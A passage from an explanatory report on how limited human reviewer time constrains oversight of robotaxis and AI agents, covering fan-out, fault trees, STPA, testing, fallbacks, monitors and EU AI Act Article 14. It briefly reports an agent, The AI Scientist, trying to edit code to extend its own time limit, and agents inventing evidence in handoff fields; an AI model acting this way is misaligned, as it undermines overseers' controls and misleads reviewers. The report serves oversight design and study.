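Waymo's cars have stalled in groups since then. On 4 July 2026, dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed congestion, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* reports that within weeks the mayor asked the state for new standards.

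The stoppages on 4 July show that one event can still disable many of the cars at once. They do not show that the blackout remedy failed, because that remedy concerns dark traffic signals and the problem that night was traffic. Determining whether the remote assistants were overloaded again would require the number of requests and the waiting times from that night. Waymo withheld figures of this kind at the hearing.

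Two events in November 2026 reveal even less about the remedy. The DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order concerns how the cars drive, not how quickly people answer them. In the same week, several cars stalled in flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Floods, like blackouts, affect many cars at once, but a team of 70 should be able to handle far more than several stalled cars.

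### How many systems can one person manage?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, researchers in human-robot interaction, proposed a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. If a car drives for 19.5 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is (19.5 + 0.5) / 0.5, or 40 cars per person. A team of 70 could manage 2,800 cars.

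In a blackout, the cars request help more often. If the neglect time falls to 5.5 minutes, the fan-out drops to 12, and the same team can manage only 840 cars. In a fleet of 1,200, about 360 cars would then be waiting at any moment, each for about two and a half minutes. The queue levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. The earlier illustration ignored this by keeping the rate of requests fixed. If unfamiliar scenes also doubled the time per request to a minute, the fan-out would fall to 6.5 and the team's limit to 455 cars.

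A company that measures fan-out on ordinary days will therefore overestimate how many systems its staff can handle in an emergency. Even on an ordinary day, the formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots take turns perfectly and the person is never idle. The queueing formula shows how long the waits become as a single overseer gets close to being constantly busy.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

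Software agents also depend on people whose time is limited. Of the 86 deployed systems in the study that Wang and colleagues cite, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. The amount of checking an agent creates for people depends on more than its accuracy.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The researchers, most of whom work at Scale AI, then looked for the cheapest rule for deciding which answers to send to a clinician so that the whole process reached a chosen level of reliability. They tested that rule, unchanged, on cases they had not used to choose it.

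GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital with 1,000 audits a day would have to review 96 more with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, or 16 extra hours of work at ten minutes each. An agent needs less review if its stated confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong, because people then spend less time checking correct answers.

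These percentages depend on the method. A perfect reviewer could raise either system to 76% by checking only about 12% or 13% of its answers at random. The required shares can be higher because the rule must pass a statistical test on new cases, and because they depend on how reliable the evaluators assume the reviewer to be. The comparison shows that two agents with nearly equal scores can create very different amounts of work, but a hospital could not use the percentages to plan its own staffing.

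They are also averages over many cases. Suppose an agent does 100 audits an hour and sends 30 of them to reviewers who can handle 40. One morning the hospital changes the format of its records, the agent's confidence falls on almost every audit, and it sends 90. After an hour 50 audits are waiting, and the last will wait another 75 minutes. The reviewers normally had a quarter of their time free, but the format change affected nearly every audit at once, as the blackout affected the cars.

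In programming, a backlog can build up without any such event, because agents can write code faster than people can read it. In the coding experiment from the previous section, people who fixed a silent fault took 10.8 minutes on average, and people who missed it took 5.8. A reviewer who spent 10.8 minutes on each change could get through about 44 in eight hours without a break. If the agents proposed 60 a day, the backlog would grow by 16 a day and reach 80 after five days. At 5.8 minutes per change, the reviewer would finish all 60 in less than six hours. A manager who looked only at the backlog would prefer the faster reviewer, even if that reviewer missed more faults.

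Waiting creates more work here too. While a change waits for review, the team keeps altering the rest of the program, so the agent may have to revise the change and the reviewer may have to reread it. If a quarter of the changes need a second reading, 60 changes a day become 75 reviews. A reviewer who spent 5.8 minutes on each could still finish in a little over seven hours, but one who spent 10.8 minutes would fall behind by 31 reviews a day instead of 16.

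## Testing the whole and loosening the dependence

A shortage of reviewers' time is harder to notice in advance when it appears only in an emergency than when they fall behind every day. Suppose a new version of an online shop's checkout program has a fault that will start losing orders in 10 minutes. An AI agent takes 3 minutes to diagnose the fault and 1 to alert the engineer on call. She needs 4 minutes to understand the situation and 1 to approve a repair, which takes the agent another 2. The whole response takes 11 minutes, so the shop loses orders even though nobody makes a mistake and no tool breaks.

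A company can look for coupled failures on paper before it deploys anything, and then test the whole arrangement under load. It can also change the design, although every change adds a new dependence.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the outcome an organisation wants to prevent and works backwards through its causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to occur together. The tree gives the minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of component failures that make the system fail. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure.

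Suppose the shop puts a second engineer on call, and either engineer can approve the repair. The repair now fails if the agent misses the fault, if the repair tool breaks, or if both engineers miss their alerts. If each engineer misses 5% of alerts, multiplication gives a 0.25% chance that both do. But if both alerts pass through one messaging service that is down 1% of the time, the chance is about 1.2%, even though each engineer still misses only 5% overall. The tree needs another cut set containing only the messaging service.

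Analysts can add a common cause to a fault tree once they have thought of it, but drawing the tree does not reveal it. At every AND gate, they have to ask what the branches share, such as a supplier, a login system or a maintenance crew.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this kind of failure logic to agents that look up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the chemical's web page and another captures it as images. Three models then read the images separately, and a program keeps the statements that most of them report. Tripling the last step cannot correct a wrong page, because all three models would read it. The voting program can fail too, so the chance that this step fails is

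v + (1 − v) × a

where v is the chance that the voting program fails and a is the chance that at least two models are wrong. If v is 5%, no number of extra models can bring the total below 5%.

The researchers tested the last step on nine chemicals, ten times each. For the seven chemicals with several hazard statements, the best model made no errors, while the other two were wrong on 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about three runs, and the vote would have failed each time, but it failed only once. Assuming independence therefore overestimated how often the vote would fail here, though nine chemicals are too few for a general conclusion.

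A calculation is also of little use if nobody acts on it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early estimate that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from calculating such risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

The 11-minute repair is hard to represent in a fault tree, because the tree consists of failures and every part of the repair worked. An analyst could add "the response takes too long" as an event, but only if they already suspected the problem.

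### STPA, a method for parts that all work

Leveson, who criticised both Perrow and his opponents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, but the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

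STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what controls each process, with which commands, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

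In the shop, the loss is customers' orders, and the hazard is a checkout that keeps accepting orders it cannot save. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint on the design: the checkout must stop accepting orders when it cannot save them. The third step considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the engineer's approval, they might be:

| How the approval can be unsafe | Example in the shop |
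|---|---|
| She does not give it | The agent has the right repair ready, but she never answers |
| She gives it when it does harm | She approves a return to the old version, which cannot read the new order records |
| She gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She approves the repair before the agent has saved the waiting orders |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Her approval stays valid for an hour, and the agent uses it for a different fault |

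In the last row, the engineer, the agent and the approval system all work, so a search for broken parts would probably miss the problem.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, in less time. They developed and promote the method, and the handbook gives few details of those comparisons. STPA can produce more material than a team can use. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only 5 components and 20 commands could generate 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. A team can rank these by the losses they lead to, but STPA is a worst-case method and gives no probabilities. Where failure rates are known, a fault tree can help the team decide which scenarios to deal with first.

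Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that itself analyses hazards, treating the language model, the programs that check its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. One hazard it identifies is that someone emails a report with unresolved errors. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) repeats STPA after adding safeguards, to check whether they introduce new problems, and finds language models useful for working through the checklist. This saves effort, but a model that shares a blind spot with the agents may miss the same hazard.

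### Tests in four stages

An analysis on paper depends on what its authors can imagine. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents together in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm:

1. Simulations present the agents with simplified problems.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but keep the agents isolated from real systems.
3. A pilot lets them do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
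4. In full deployment, monitoring continues to look for known and unknown failures.

The team should investigate any surprising result before moving to the next stage. It should repeat each simulation, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. It should also test the agents with the prompts and tools they will have in deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that a team that changes a prompt's wording or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent.

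A pilot can hide problems the team needs to find. If two engineers closely watch ten agents, they may settle misunderstandings between the agents without recording them. When the company expands to a hundred agents with the same two engineers, each engineer has fifty to watch instead of five.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. With a factor of 3, a 2% failure rate becomes 6%. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement, and a failure that never appeared in testing still has an estimated rate of zero after multiplication. The team therefore also has to disrupt the system deliberately, which it can do by switching off tools, interrupting messages, imposing deadlines or adding a malfunctioning agent. Reid and colleagues want the people who run these tests to be independent of the developers,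 or to have incentives to find faults, because developers have a delivery date to meet.

They also propose measuring how long a manager takes to trace a bad plan back to the single wrong number that caused it. A similar test for the checkout repair would show whether 4 minutes is a realistic estimate of how long the engineer needs to understand the fault.

### Rehearsing with tools and people together

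The shop's agents and its engineer might each do well when tested separately. The company could simulate five faults at once and find that the agents diagnose each in 3 minutes, then send the engineer one alert and find that she answers promptly. Neither test would show what happens when five agents alert her at the same time.

A joint rehearsal puts the tools and the people under pressure at the same time. The company creates several harmless faults in a copy of the shop, slows down the database, and has the agents send their alerts to the person on call. It times every stage from the start of the fault, not from the arrival of the alert. Someone also tries to stop an agent while the usual login is unavailable. The rehearsal continues after the tools recover, since the backlog may be harder to handle than the original faults.

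The evidence for such rehearsals comes mainly from failures where nobody had held a realistic one, such as Operation Eagle Claw and the Microsoft outage. It does not prove that a rehearsal would have prevented either failure.

No company can rehearse every situation. Six conditions that may each be present or absent, such as a slow database or a missing engineer, have 64 possible combinations. They form only 15 pairs, few enough for a company to test. But tests of pairs might have missed the Microsoft outage, which followed three simultaneous unusual conditions combined with a hidden defect. People also respond faster when they expect a drill. A surprise rehearsal gives more realistic response times, but somebody else has to answer the real alerts while it runs.

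### Spare capacity and limits on work

A second engineer would remove the wait when two alerts arrive together. But spare capacity usually uses something that other parts of the system need, as extra helicopters in Iran would have used the fuel reserve. The second engineer also needs regular practice, and if her manager fills her quiet weeks with other work, she no longer provides spare capacity.

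Demand can exceed even a large reserve, so the tools also need limits on how much work they accept. For example, software can cap retries at 10% of new requests. With 100 new requests a second, a failing service would receive at most 110, compared with 400 if every client made four attempts. Limits on incoming work also helped AWS's engineers clear the EC2 overload in 2025.

A limit forces somebody to decide which requests to refuse, and it may also push demand elsewhere. If agents are told to ask a person whenever a tool refuses them, a limit that protects the database will flood the engineer with requests. Her queue therefore needs its own protection, such as a program that combines alerts about the same fault, so that she receives one alert instead of forty when forty agents lose access to the same database. But she then depends on the program to group alerts correctly, and a separate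 fault with similar symptoms could go unnoticed.

### Rules for stopping and for conflicting instructions

An organisation that sets an abort criterion must also plan what happens after an abort, because stopping can be dangerous too, as it was at Desert One. For an AI agent, the criterion must be stored where the agent cannot change it. Reid and colleagues cite an example from the developers of The AI Scientist, an agent that runs its own research experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it.

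The criterion also makes the decision depend on a measurement, which can fail. Suppose the shop stops its checkout after ten lost orders. If the program that counts them crashes, the count may stay at zero while orders disappear. The shop should treat a missing count as a warning.

Priority rules have a similar weakness. The crews over Überlingen needed one clear rule for whether to follow a controller or TCAS. But a rule that always favours an automatic safeguard can fail when the safeguard has the wrong information. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft on the runway, and a protective system prevents them from deploying in the air. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine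 power, which pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

Software can enforce priority with a lock, which lets only one agent or person change the checkout program at a time. If the agent that holds the lock crashes, everyone else has to wait, so locks usually expire after a set time. A slow agent may resume work after its lock has expired, while another agent is already making changes. The delayed Enactor at AWS caused a similar problem. The program should therefore check the lock again at each change.

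A deployment also needs a rule for who may stop an agent. If several people can abort an operation directly, they can act quickly, but Leveson and Thomas warn that each may assume another will do it. A chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible but slows the response. One compromise is to let anyone stop an agent but allow only one named person to restart it.

### Structured handoff notes

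The longest stage of the checkout repair is the 4 minutes the engineer spends finding out what happened. A note with fixed fields could shorten this. The fields would cover the faulty version, the evidence for the diagnosis, what the agent has tried, what it proposes, whether the engineer can undo the repair, and when the shop will start losing orders. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends structured messages, extracts from the original sources and as few handoffs as possible.

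A fixed format also lets software check a handoff before the next agent relies on it. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a program that checks handoffs against written rules without using a language model. For example, if a contract allows a 10% discount and the pricing agent applies 40%, the program stops the handoff. The tests covered six simulated workflows, from invoicing to hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents each and planted errors.

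The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. Elina, who works at SynWe, the company that developed the program, then found that three of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success, even if it interrupted sound work. A manual review of all 94 stops classified 35 (37%) as false alarms. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with the program than without it. In the comparisons that excluded unexplained stops, scores rose by about 8% to 29% in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth.

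The false alarms came from defects in the checks, not from the agents. Elina later fixed the defects but tested the fixes only by replaying saved results, without running the agents again. The correction is useful to anyone who evaluates a safeguard, because it shows that catching every error isn't enough, since a program that stops everything would do that too. It also shows that the jobs now depend on the checks, because one badly written rule can halt every job that passes through it.

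A form can also introduce errors. An agent that has to fill in an "evidence" field may invent evidence, as agents did in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The form should accept "not checked" as an answer.

### An early-warning monitor

If a monitor catches an error early, every later stage has more time. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor a group of agents. After each step, the model either lets them continue or raises an alarm that names the step and the agent at fault. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success.

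In tests on mathematics, programming and open-ended research questions, the monitor identified the exact step in 59.5% of the failed runs and raised an alarm in 2.4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, identified the step in 54.0% of the failed runs but raised an alarm in 43.2% of the sound ones. The monitor did less well on the research questions, scoring 48.7 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed errors and wrongly placed alarms, compared with 77.4 on mathematics and 78.9 on programming. On runs from a separate collection, it identified the right step 57.7% of the time.

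If failures are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a decisive error, the monitor would identify the right step in about 6 and interrupt about 24 successful runs. If 100 of the runs contain one, it would identify the right step in about 60 and interrupt about 22 successful runs. These figures may also be better than a company would see in practice, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the goal. Ordinary successful runs include such slips, and some might set off the alarm.

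In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton. The monitor identified the right agent but placed the error at the fifth step instead of the third. One of the larger models raised an alarm at the second step, before the error, and another never raised one.

Someone has to respond to the monitor's alarms, and if that is the on-call engineer, the monitor adds to her queue. At two seconds a step, it would also add a minute to a thirty-step job, and the checkout repair was already a minute late.

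### Ten minutes to repair a fault

Suppose the structured note lets the engineer understand the checkout fault in 2 minutes instead of 4, so the repair now takes 9 minutes. One evening, the shop's warehouse system fails at the same time as the checkout. She deals with the warehouse alert first, and the checkout waits 5 minutes.

| Illustration, in minutes | Original | Better note | Better note, second alert |
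|---|---|---|---|
| The agent diagnoses the fault | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The alert reaches the engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The alert waits for her | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| She works out what happened | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| She decides | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent makes the repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 14 |

Even if she could understand the fault and decide instantly, the repair in the last column would take 11 minutes. With nobody else on call, only a fallback that needs no approval can meet the deadline. If the agent restores the previous version of the checkout, which also takes 2 minutes, it can finish 5 minutes after the fault begins.

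The fallback can start later than that. With the better note, the engineer normally decides at minute 7. If the fallback starts at minute 7.5 unless she has answered, she normally keeps control, and the agent still finishes at minute 9.5 when she doesn't answer in time. Half a minute is not much to spare, so a cautious company would start the fallback earlier and accept that it will sometimes act before she does.

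Restoring the old version is safe only if it can still read the shop's records. If the new version has changed how the database stores orders, the old one could damage them. The company can check this when it releases the new version. If the old version cannot read the records, or nobody has checked, the fallback should stop taking new orders and show customers a message. The shop then loses some sales but keeps its existing orders, and the engineer can reopen the checkout with one command.

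The fallback should not write new code, delete records or issue refunds, because these actions are hard to undo if the diagnosis is wrong. It should act only once. If the fault returns after the agent restores the old version, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the agent should close the checkout and wait. In either case, it must tell the engineer what it did so she does not start a second repair.

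Pausing is safe for a shop, but the stopped Waymo cars blocked fire engines, so designers need to decide for each system what it can safely do without help.

A fallback must also keep working when the part it protects has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose environmental control system could remove smoke if a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, the unit that powered this system also shut down, so the valves could not move and the smoke could not get out properly. In the shop, a fallback that shares the checkout's servers or login could fail for the same reason.

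If the fallback works well, engineers may come to rely on it and answer alerts more slowly. The company can watch for this by recording every use of the fallback as a missed deadline, even when no order was lost.

### Does another approval help?

Human approval limits the harm from errors nobody foresaw. Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, much as companies require senior approval for large payments. They also point out that an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions. The engineer may know something that no agent does, such as that the shop's biggest sale of the year starts in five minutes. Because AI checkers can share blind spots, a person with different information may also catch an error that several of them miss.

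However, the person can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues would give a human reviewer a failure probability in the failure logic, like any other component, although they did not test this. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people left most of the silent faults unfixed even without a deadline. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who receive too many alerts start to ignore important ones, and that a remedy for one risk can make another worse. Waiting for an approval can also make the repair late.

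A rough calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 4% of the agent's proposed repairs are wrong, and each wrong repair costs $50,000. An engineer who catches 40% of them saves 0.04 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $800 per repair. If waiting for her approval makes 10% of repairs late, at $5,000 each, the delay costs $500 per repair, and the approval is worth having. In a busy hour, she might catch only 20% of the wrong repairs while 30% of all repairs are late. The approval then saves $400 per repair and costs $1,500. Because a heavy workload makes her both slower and less accurate, an approval that helps on a quiet day can do harm in an emergency.

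*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests directing human review to the most uncertain or severe cases. A company can require approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, even if the delay is expensive. If a type of action is easy to reverse, the engineer can approve the whole category in advance, when she has time to think. The shop's fallback is an example, since a person chose what it may do and when. This approach depends on how well the software sorts the cases, because no one will review a dangerous repair that it labels as routine.

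### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

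The article does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from this requirement. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

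Neither article sets a maximum response time or limits the number of systems per overseer. A provider could install a stop button that works in a test, while the organisation using the system has too few overseers for anyone to press it in time. A joint rehearsal would expose this. Because the system must also stop in a safe state, cutting off an agent halfway through a job may not be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, including recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that repairs a shop's checkout would probably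 not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply and its owner would have to decide how much oversight it needs.
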